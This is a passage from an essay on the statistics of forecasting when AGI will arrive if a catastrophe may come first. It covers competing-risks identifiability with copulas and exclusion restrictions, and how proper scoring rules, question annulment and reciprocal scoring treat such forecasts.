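Those factors, however, have a shared cause in how much computing AGI needs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a human brain at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and their uncertainty about how AGI would compare spanned several powers of ten. More efficient algorithms would lower both running costs and the number of chips and power stations needed. If AGI needs no more than a million silicon wafers, they put the chance of producing enough chips and power at 86% or higher, rather than 46%. Suppose someone accepts that 86%, raises the chance of meeting the cost target to 60%,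 sets both software factors to 100% and leaves robots at 60%. The product of the technical factors is then 31%, and the forecast is 12%. The 60% for cost is only an illustration, but one belief about computing can change several factors at once.

Faster technical progress also affects the derailment factors. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders advise forecasters who expect transformative AGI within five or ten years to substantially lower their forecasts of derailment. At a constant risk of 4.9% a year, the chance of avoiding derailment is 61% over ten years and 78% over five. But they think the risk of war and regulation rises as AGI comes closer, which would lower those figures. A forecaster who updates the technical factors for 2026 but keeps the 0.38 chance of avoiding derailment therefore assumes, perhaps unknowingly, that the shorter wait and the higher annual risk exactly offset each other.

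## Could extra data or a fixed formula reveal the hidden dates?

Tsiatis's theorem concerns a record that contains only the date and type of each first event. Statisticians usually have more information about their cases. Hospital records include each patient's age and whether she smokes, and employment records may show the same person losing a job twice. Sometimes this extra information, or a formula fixed in advance, lets statisticians calculate the hidden dates without setting the dependence by judgement. These methods need many cases, so we can try them on the million invented planets before returning to our one history.

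### Factors that vary between cases

The theorem that Heckman and Honoré proved in *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (1989) gets round Tsiatis's result with the help of measured factors. Suppose each planet has a measured factor x, such as its number of researchers. The model, as restated by Heckman and Taber in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*, is

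P(A > a and C > c) = K(exp(−φ₁(x)Z₁(a)), exp(−φ₂(x)Z₂(c))).

Z₁ describes how AGI's hazard accumulates over time on every planet, and φ₁(x) is a multiplier that depends on the factor. Z₂ and φ₂ play the same roles for catastrophe. K joins the two parts, as a copula does, and must be the same function on every planet. The analyst doesn't need to know these functions beforehand. She finds them in three steps.

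1. In the first moments nearly every planet is still open, so catastrophes have not yet removed any particular kind of planet. Comparing how often AGI comes first on planets with different values of x therefore gives φ₁(x). The same comparison for catastrophe gives φ₂(x).
2. She picks one year and looks at the share of planets still open, for every combination of the two multipliers. These shares trace out K.
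3. She looks at planets where φ₂(x) is close to zero. Catastrophes almost never happen there, so the observed dates of AGI give Z₁.

Steps 2 and 3 require the two multipliers to take every pair of positive values, so some planets must have almost no risk of catastrophe but the same prospects for AGI as dangerous ones. If the observed multipliers only halve or double a hazard, the analyst sees no such planets. The method also assumes that the factor only multiplies the hazards. She needs this assumption to apply dates from safe planets to dangerous ones. The method does allow a date of "never", since Z₁ may level off.

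Even when the conditions hold, the data may not lead to the answer. Heckman and Taber give an example with a single event and no competitor. As a special case, suppose the share of planets without AGI after t years is exp(−m√t), where m depends on a measured factor. Two accounts fit this exactly. In the first, all planets with the same m are alike, and AGI's hazard on each falls over time. In the second, each planet has its own constant hazard, and the planets differ enormously. A factor that doubles m doubles the hazard in the first account but quadruples it in the second.

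The usual theorem rules out the constant-hazard account because the average hazard across its planets is infinite. But a population with a huge, finite average can look almost the same, so a larger sample won't necessarily lead to the right account. Heckman and Taber conclude that a model can be identified in the conventional sense and still be impossible to estimate consistently.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *The Identifiability of Dependent Competing Risks Models Induced by Bivariate Frailty Models* needs only a factor with a few possible values, but its model is more restrictive. *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, by Abbring and Van den Berg, extends its results to cases observed several times. If a person is unemployed twice, the two durations share the same hidden traits, which helps to separate those traits from the effect of time.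 A civilisation cannot have a second duration, because a catastrophe as defined here permanently ends the attempt to build AGI.

### Factors that move only one date

Suppose that chip ore affects when a planet would build AGI but not when it would suffer a catastrophe, and that asteroids affect catastrophe but not AGI. Statisticians call these assumptions exclusion restrictions, since each factor is excluded from one of the two net distributions. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, showed that two such factors can determine the strength of dependence if the analyst also fixes the copula's family. For the Clayton copula of the previous section, with S as the share of planets still open, x as the amount of ore and y as the number of asteroids,

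θ = S × (∂²S/∂x∂y) / (∂S/∂x × ∂S/∂y) − 1.

If the dates are independent, S is the product of a part that depends on ore and a part that depends on asteroids, so the fraction is 1 and θ is zero. Any other result measures how far the combined effect of the two factors departs from that product.

Hiabu and colleagues tested the formula on 500 simulated samples of 100,000 cases each. The true Kendall's tau was 0.2, and the middle 90% of the estimates lay between about 0.21 and 0.24. Much smaller samples gave very noisy or biased results, because the method has to estimate the curvature of S as both factors change.

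*Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* (Akhmedov, 2026) replaces the derivatives with a comparison of four groups. Suppose these are the shares of planets still open in year 25.

| | Few asteroids | Many asteroids |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce ore | 50% | 33.3% |
| Plentiful ore | 25% | 20% |

Under the Clayton copula, S^(−θ) is the sum of a part that depends only on ore and a part that depends only on asteroids. The two diagonals of the table must therefore have the same total. Because 50% is 1/2, 33.3% is 1/3 and so on, the difference between the diagonals is

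Δ(θ) = (2^θ + 5^θ − 3^θ − 4^θ)/θ.

This difference is zero at θ = 1, because 2 + 5 = 3 + 4, and it is 2 at θ = 2. As θ approaches zero (independence), it approaches −0.18. Independence would require the products of the diagonals to match, but 50% × 20% is 10% and 33.3% × 25% is 8.3%. Akhmedov proves that for Clayton and similar families the difference crosses zero only once, as long as both factors have some effect. The table therefore fixes θ at 1 and tau at one third.

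The type of each first event provides another check. Once θ is known, Zheng and Klein's method gives AGI's net curve in each of the four groups. The two groups with scarce ore must have the same curve for AGI, because asteroids are assumed not to affect it. Likewise, the two groups with few asteroids must have the same curve for catastrophe. Relabelling some catastrophes in one group as AGI arrivals would leave the open shares and the cross-difference unchanged, but the curves would no longer match, so no value of θ would fit.

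Small errors in the shares change tau a lot. If the last share were 22% instead of 20%, tau would be 0.52, and if it were 18%, tau would be 0.14. With 500 planets in each group, an error of two points would be ordinary. In Akhmedov's simulations with 2,000 cases and weak factors, the values of tau that fitted the open shares covered on average 77% of the range he allowed. With 8,000 cases they covered 44%, and with much stronger factors 17%.

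Using the event types as well made the weak factors far more informative at 8,000 cases. But very strong factors made one type of event almost vanish from some groups. With 2,000 cases and the strongest factors, none of the 500 simulated samples could be used for the check on types.

Without a copula family, exclusion restrictions reveal much less. *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* shows that if two factors both affect only the event of interest, the data determine the ratio of their effects. On the planets, an analyst might learn that extra ore matters three times as much for AGI as extra researchers do, but not when AGI would have arrived. *Identifiability of the sign of covariate effects in the competing risks model* (2017) drops the exclusion restriction and assumes only that the copula doesn't vary with the factors. It recovers the direction of an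 effect, so the analyst might learn that ore brings AGI sooner, but not by how much.

### One answer, or an assumption that data could contradict

An assumption identifies the hidden dates if, combined with the record, it leaves only one possible account of them. It is refutable if some possible record would contradict it. The assumptions discussed so far show that these two properties are separate.

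| Assumption | Leaves one net distribution for AGI? | Could a record contradict it? |
|---|---|---|
| The two dates are independent | Yes | No, if the record is smooth |
| AGI's net hazard is constant | Not in the running example, where it can be anything from 0.03 to just under 0.04 | Yes |
| Clayton copula and two exclusion restrictions | Yes, over the period observed | Yes |

Data can never rule out independence, as Tsiatis's construction shows, but they can rule out a constant net hazard. If neither AGI nor catastrophe came to any planet for twenty years and AGI then started to arrive, its net hazard was zero for those twenty years and so could not have been constant.

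The claim in *Nonparametric regression with dependent censoring or competing risks* that informative restrictions are untestable is therefore too broad. A constant hazard and Akhmedov's combination of assumptions both narrow the answer, and both can fail a test. If Akhmedov's combination fails, the copula family, the exclusion restrictions and the assumption of stable dependence cannot all be true, but the test does not show which is false.

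Passing the test doesn't confirm the assumptions either. Even if a record with two factors fits the Clayton copula perfectly, we can apply Tsiatis's construction to each of the four groups separately and get independent dates that reproduce the whole record. In this account, at least one factor must affect both dates, since the table above rules out independence if each factor affects only one. The test can't show whether ore affects catastrophe, so the analyst has to decide that herself.

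### A formula fixed in advance

Analysts without measured factors sometimes assume a mathematical form for the distributions instead. *The Identifiability of Copula Models for Dependent Competing Risks Data with Exponentially Distributed Margins* (2023) does this with Archimedean copulas, a class that includes the Clayton and Gumbel families. It proves that if at least one of the two hidden dates has a constant net hazard, analysts can infer from the record how strongly the dates depend on each other.

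In the running example, suppose AGI's net hazard is constant. With the Clayton copula, the net curve from the previous section has a constant hazard only when θ is zero, so the analyst would report that the dates are independent and that AGI has a hazard of 0.03 and a median of 23.1 years. With a million planets, her margin of error would be tiny.

A colleague who prefers the Gumbel copula would find that AGI's net hazard is

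0.04 × 0.75^(1/θ),

where θ is now the Gumbel parameter, which can be any number from 1 upwards. The hazard is constant for every such θ, and every one reproduces the record. Her median can be anywhere from 17.3 to 23.1 years. The theorem must therefore rely on conditions that exclude this case. The planets give no reason to prefer one copula to the other, because both fit perfectly. The exact date comes from choosing Clayton.

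The estimates also depend on the other assumption. If the first analyst keeps the Clayton copula but assumes a never-share of 10% instead of a constant hazard, she gets a tau of −0.43 and a median of 25.2 years, again with a perfect fit.

Schwarz and colleagues asked whether an analyst who already knew both net distributions could find the copula. She could within many common families of copulas, but not within the class of all symmetric copulas, which treat the two events alike. Schwarz and colleagues describe the practical relevance of this setting as limited, and for AGI it would assume the answer, because AGI's net distribution is what we are trying to find.

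They also show that, for some families, a forecaster needs only one known distribution if the date of the first event is independent of its type. The running example meets that condition. If a forecaster somehow knew that catastrophe's net median was 32 years, the Clayton copula would give AGI a median of 20.1 years, and the Gumbel copula 19.7. These are close because both formulas spread the dependence smoothly over time. Bedford and Meilijson proved that, without a formula, knowing even the whole net distribution of catastrophe would not narrow the possibilities for AGI's at all. Schwarz and colleagues left open whether any smaller Archimedean family would suffice when both distributions are unknown.

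### Catastrophes that a civilisation survives

If a cancer patient relapses and later dies, a doctor sees both dates, but if the patient dies first, the relapse never happens. In 2001, Fine, Jiang and Chappell named this pattern semi-competing risks, meaning that one event can hide the other but not the reverse. Survivable wars and AGI follow the same pattern, because AGI can still arrive after such a war, but if AGI comes first, we never see when the war would have happened.

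Data of this kind reveal part of the dependence directly. *Statistical Analysis of Illness–Death Processes and Semicompeting Risks Data* (Xu, Kalbfleisch and Tai, 2010) describes how Fine and colleagues estimated it with a Clayton copula. Applied to planets, the method compares pairs in which the first war came before either planet had AGI, and checks whether the planet with the earlier war also had the earlier AGI. Under the Clayton copula this happens with probability (1 + θ)/(2 + θ). If it happens in three pairs out of four, θ is 2 and tau is 0.5.

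The dates of wars that would have come after AGI still cannot be recovered. Weijing Wang points out that when one event can hide another, the record cannot identify the distribution of the event that can be hidden. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that such dates have no physical meaning, much as Prentice and colleagues argued about latent times in general. Xu and colleagues prefer a model with three hazards, which for the planets are the hazards of a war, of AGI before any war, and of AGI after a war.

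Suppose the hazard of war is 1% a year, and the hazard of AGI is 3% a year before a war and 1.5% a year after one. War may have halved the speed of research on planets whose prospects were as good as any others', or it may have done no harm to research and struck planets where research was already slow. Both explanations give the same dates for wars and AGI. But without wars, the median time to AGI would be 23.1 years if war slowed research and 24.7 years if it did not.

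Xu and colleagues show that Fine and colleagues' version matches a model in which patients differ in frailty and a relapse does not change the hazard of death for a patient of given frailty. The equivalent assumption for AGI is that a war reflects how research is going but does not affect it. Few wars large enough to matter would leave research unaffected, and one that did would be a poor guide to a war that ended research. The dependence measured between AGI's date and survivable wars could therefore differ greatly from the dependence between AGI's date and permanent catastrophes, which still hide that date.

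### Why one history is not enough

Each of these methods compares cases, and humanity is one unfinished case. Heckman and Taber show that factors which change over time also help with identification, and the computing power used in AI research has changed. But their results still use the dates of events across many cases, so they can't be applied to a single history in which no first event has happened.

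Records of other technologies include arrivals, delays and unfinished attempts. A forecaster might use them to estimate how long hard inventions take, if she can argue that AGI resembles those technologies. But no catastrophe has ever permanently ended advanced industry, so she cannot use these records to learn how the date of an invention depends on the date of such a catastrophe.

Comparing countries doesn't solve the problem either. A catastrophe that ends AI research everywhere cuts off every country's record at the same moment, and the first AGI anywhere changes the prospects of all the other countries. Two hundred countries would therefore give about one row of data. Past regional collapses did cut off some societies' records while others continued, but the date when a collapsed society would have invented printing, for example, is also hidden. A neighbour's date can replace it only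 if the two societies had similar prospects, which is the assumption in question.

Suppose we had the planets and needed a factor that changes AGI's date but not catastrophe's. The price of chips could affect both. Cheap computing speeds up AI research, which needs a great deal of it, but it also helps people who design weapons or pathogens. It could also reduce the danger by making Taiwan's factories less worth fighting over.

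Suppose the dates of AGI and catastrophe are independent. AGI's hazard is 2% a year on planets where chips are expensive and 4% where they are cheap. Catastrophe's hazard is 0.5% a year on calm planets and 1.5% on tense ones, but cheap chips double these rates to 1% and 3%.

| Still open in year 25 | Calm | Tense |
|---|---|---|
| Expensive chips | 53.5% | 41.7% |
| Cheap chips | 28.7% | 17.4% |

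An analyst who wrongly assumes that chip prices don't affect catastrophe, and uses the Clayton copula, gets a tau of −0.87. She would conclude that early AGI goes with late catastrophe, when the dates are actually unrelated. If she repeats the test in year 50, she gets −0.30. Because the two results disagree, she can infer that some assumption is wrong, but it could be the copula or the assumption about chip prices.

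A factor that affects catastrophe but not AGI is easier to find. The number of large asteroids near a planet's orbit surely has no effect on how its AI research would go if none of them hit. But asteroids are a tiny part of the danger on a planet like ours, which weakens the test because its power depends on the product of the two factors' effects. Wars and engineered plagues account for far more of the risk, but the things that make them more likely, such as rivalry between states or better biotechnology, probably affect AI research too.

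A forecaster can still apply the two-by-two table to her own beliefs. She could state the chance that neither event has happened by 2051 for each combination of cheap or expensive chips and many or few asteroids. If she accepts the exclusion restrictions and the Clayton copula, her four answers imply a tau, which she can compare with the one she would have chosen directly. This checks whether her judgements are consistent but adds no evidence about the world. It also requires more precision than most forecasters have, since changing one answer from 18% to 22% can move tau from 0.14 to 0.52.

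## Can a forecast of the undisturbed date be scored?

A forecaster's claims about histories cut short by catastrophe would be more credible if she had a good record of making such claims, and establishing that record requires scoring them. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating the probabilities she actually believes.

Some natural scoring rules are not proper. The *Scores FAQ* from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, describes a rule that scores a forecaster by the probability she gave to whatever happened. If she is asked whether a fair die will land on six and honestly answers one in six, her average score is 0.72, but if she claims 5%, it is 0.80. The logarithmic score fixes this by giving her a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of that probability. Her average penalty is then 0.45 for the honest answer and 0.54 for the false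 one.

### Opposite beliefs, equal scores

Two forecasters, Carla and Dana, both accept the running example's hazards of 3% a year for AGI and 1% for catastrophe. Carla believes AGI was impossible in every history where catastrophe came first. Dana believes AGI was exactly one year away in each of those histories when catastrophe struck. Carla's net median is 27.5 years and Dana's is 17.6, a gap almost as wide as the Peterson bounds allow.

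Guan (2021), in *A Proper Scoring Rule for Validation of Competing Risks Models*, extends the logarithmic score to competing risks. When an event happens, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability density the forecaster gave to that type of event at that time. If nothing has happened yet, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to no event by then. Guan proves that only the true crude probabilities achieve the best expected score.

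Suppose a catastrophe strikes in 2050, 24 years from now. Carla and Dana both gave this a density of 0.01 exp(−0.04 × 24) per year, so each receives a penalty of −ln(0.01) + 0.96, or 5.57. The table adds a third forecaster, Erik, who swaps the two hazards.

| What the record shows | Carla | Dana | Erik |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI comes first, in year 14 | 4.07 | 4.07 | 5.17 |
| Catastrophe comes first, in year 24 | 5.57 | 5.57 | 4.47 |
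| Neither has happened by year 24 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Either kind of first event gives Erik a different score from Carla and Dana, but no record can give Carla and Dana different scores, whatever the scoring rule. For any question the first event settles, they give the same probability to each possible answer, and the score depends only on those probabilities and the answer. Their average scores would be identical even over a million planets.

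*Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same limit for dates hidden because observation stopped too early. It applies the process that hid the data to each forecast and scores the result. Two forecasts with equal expected scores therefore agree about what researchers can observe, but may disagree about the hidden dates.

To get further, Jonkers and colleagues assume that, among cases with the same measured characteristics, the date when observation stops is independent of the hidden date. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (2022) also relies on independence. If we applied such a score to AGI and treated a catastrophe as the end of observation, Carla and Dana would get different scores, but the score would favour the independent equivalent whether or not it was true.

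For example, suppose the dates are dependent and AGI's true net hazard is 3.46% a year, as in the earlier account with a Gumbel copula. Over many planets, a forecaster who correctly reports 3.46% has an average penalty of 3.388, while one who wrongly reports 3% has 3.380. The gap is small, but over a million planets the wrong forecaster would reliably have the lower penalty.

### When AGI comes first, and when it does not

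If AGI arrives in 2040, everyone can see the date, and it answers both the net and the crude question for this history. It does not test what Carla and Dana believe about histories that end in catastrophe, because this is not one of them.

Scoring their net forecasts against the 2040 date would still favor Dana, with a penalty of 3.77 against Carla's 4.07. Carla puts 25% on "never", which cannot improve her score if AGI arrives, while Dana spreads that 25% over actual dates. This gives Dana an advantage even if Carla is right about every closed history.

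If catastrophe comes first, the undisturbed date can't be observed. There may also be nobody left to score the forecast, or nobody who cares. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, compares the problem to asking an employee for the chance that her firm will go bankrupt next quarter. If she gets paid only after the quarter ends, she has a strong incentive to answer zero, since she collects nothing if the firm fails. Lehmann expects experts on global catastrophes to find rewards after the catastrophe similarly unappealing.

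Lehmann points out that a proper scoring rule remains proper even if the organiser checks only a few answers, provided that every answer is equally likely to be checked. Catastrophe violates this condition because the chance of a check depends on the outcome.

### What annulling a question rewards

When events overturn one of a question's key assumptions, Metaculus annuls the question and does not score it. If someone asked when AGI would arrive "assuming no catastrophe" and a catastrophe came first, Metaculus would presumably annul the question.

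Forecasters would then do best to report the conditional forecast rather than the net one, because only histories in which AGI comes first would be scored. The next table gives the average penalty for four answers in those histories.

| Forecast submitted | Median | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 17.3 years | 4.22 |
| Dana's net forecast | 17.6 years | 4.22 |
| Net forecast with independent dates | 23.1 years | 4.26 |
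| Carla's net forecast | 27.5 years | 4.51 |

Carla comes last even if she is right. She can score better by submitting the conditional forecast, although she doesn't believe it answers the question. Alice, the forecaster in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, would likewise score best by moving her median from 50 years to 29.3 years.

Questions with a deadline have the same problem. Metaculus offers conditional pairs, in which forecasters estimate the chance of one event if another happens and if it doesn't. One pair could cover the chance of AGI by 2050 if a catastrophe ends the research first, and if none does. The first half is useless here because its answer is zero by definition. It concerns the real world after a catastrophe rather than a world without one.

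The other half counts only if no catastrophe ends the research by 2050. AGI has arrived by then in 54.7% of the histories without such a catastrophe, so Carla and Dana would both do best to answer 54.7%, even though their net probabilities for AGI by 2050 are 46.3% and 61.3%.

An organiser could instead resolve the question as "AGI did not arrive" when a catastrophe comes first. The crude forecast, with its median of 27.5 years, would then score best. The choice of rule can therefore change the best-scoring median by ten years even if forecasters' beliefs about AI stay the same.

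If a catastrophe annuls the question, forecasters can ignore catastrophes without penalty. Scoring only the catastrophes would distort forecasts in the opposite direction, by letting forecasters always predict one. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 observations and compared a forecaster who made the best possible use of the information with an alarmist who always predicted far too high. Over all the observations, the good forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the alarmist's was 2.51. Over roughly the highest 5% of observations, the alarmist's average error was lower, at 1.16 compared with 1.35.

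### Scoring the crude forecasts and the early signs

One substitute is to score only forecasts that the first event can settle. Guan's rule scores forecasts of that event's date and type together. *Survival Models* (2024) constructs proper scores for the crude probability of each event by a chosen date. A forecaster could submit crude probabilities for AGI and catastrophe, and separately publish her assumption about closed histories, which would not be scored.

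This is the most defensible substitute, but it is slow. With the running example's hazards, there is a 67% chance that neither event will have happened after ten years. If neither has, Carla, Dana and Erik would all have a penalty of 0.40, while a forecaster who put the two hazards at a combined 2% a year would have 0.20. That difference is weak evidence, because ten years without either event are only about 1.2 times as likely under her forecast as under theirs.

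Scoring also needs care when a question can close early. Metaculus averages scores over the time a question is open. It gives the example of whether a new human will land on the Moon before 2030, which can close early only if the answer is yes. If the average stopped at the landing, forecasters could gain by predicting close to 100% at first and lowering their forecasts later. Metaculus prevents this by assigning a score of zero to the time from the landing to the planned closing date. Forecasts of AGI by 2050 need the same treatment.

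Forecasts of near-term precursors could be scored sooner. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel made predictions about hard programming problems, and an AI system soon surpassed those predictions. Forecasters could also be asked about the link between AGI and catastrophe, such as whether a government will threaten to attack a rival's data centres by 2030. If Dana expects AGI to be close in every closed history because wars break out over nearly finished projects, she should expect such threats to become more common as AI improves. Repeated failures of that prediction would count against her reason.

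Precursor results would not settle the hidden date, because Tsiatis's construction still works within each group of histories that share the same results. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe the proxies for long-run outcomes in this field as "elusive". They also allow that gains in information may reach only one to five years ahead, though they argue that even this could be very valuable.

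### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring can score forecasts without waiting for the event. Organisers divide forecasters into two groups that work separately, then pay each forecaster according to how closely her answer matches the other group's median. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes the method for questions that nobody can settle, including what would have happened under a different policy. If forecasters expect the other group to look for the truth, their best strategy is to look for it too. Organisers can also pay immediately, which removes Lehmann's problem of rewards that arrive after a catastrophe.

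To test the method, Karger and colleagues used questions that did have answers. In June 2021, they randomly assigned 1,284 people recruited online to three conditions and asked them to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the temperature in New York. For each quantity, people gave a median and four other percentiles.

- 423 people could win $100 for accuracy, measured against the actual outcomes with a Brier score, which is based on squared errors.
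- 428 people could win $100 for matching a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments.
- 433 people knew that nobody would score them, and a random draw decided who won $100.

The next table shows the typical error in each condition. Karger and colleagues measured error relative to the unscored group's average, so a more negative figure is better.

| Condition | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five percentiles |
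|---|---|---|
| Scored against outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored against superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Not scored | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| The superforecasters themselves | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scored conditions did not differ significantly on the main measure, which was for the median forecast (p = 0.40). Reciprocal scoring did slightly worse on the other measure (p = 0.03). Both scored conditions clearly beat the unscored one.

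The result is encouraging, but the experiment did not fully test the method. Lehmann points out that participants were predicting superforecasters instead of their peers. If they assumed that superforecasters would be close to the truth, they had more reason to seek the truth themselves than if they had been predicting their peers.

### When both groups make the same mistake

In a second study, Karger and colleagues recruited two teams of about a dozen forecasters with strong records. In August 2020, the teams estimated how many American deaths from COVID-19 each of 13 policies would prevent. Each forecaster's pay depended on how close her estimates were to the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020.

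Nobody could check the policy estimates directly, but the teams had also forecast total deaths without any new policy. Their pooled median for 2020 was 280,000, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For all of 2021, they predicted about 110,000, and the country had recorded almost 317,000 by the end of September. These errors show that close agreement on one set of questions can accompany a large error on another, though not that the method failed, since good forecasters can be wrong about a surprising pandemic.

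Karger and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters could all settle on a lazy answer, since each would lose money by departing from it alone. They suggest including forecasters whom everyone knows to be diligent. They also worry that someone with private information would leave it out because the other team might not have it, so they suggest making teams large enough that someone on the other team probably does. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* raises a related doubt about the COVID-19 estimates. If one published study is clearly the best, both teams can agree by copying it.

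These remedies work less well for AGI's hidden date. Karger and colleagues' model assumes that each forecaster receives an independent signal that is right on average, so their errors cancel out in the group. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known, but nobody has ever learned how a history that was cut off would have continued. No forecaster can therefore have a record on such questions, and nothing would correct a bias that they all share.

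Independence could easily become such a bias, because it is the usual assumption. Suppose the other group adopts it and gives a median of 23.1 years. Carla's forecast of 27.5 years is off by 4.4 years and Dana's 17.6 by 5.5, so Carla earns more. If the other group believes that many catastrophes are wars over AGI and gives 19.8 years, Dana earns more. Reciprocal scoring does separate Carla from Dana, but only by how close each is to a median that depends on the other group's assumptions.
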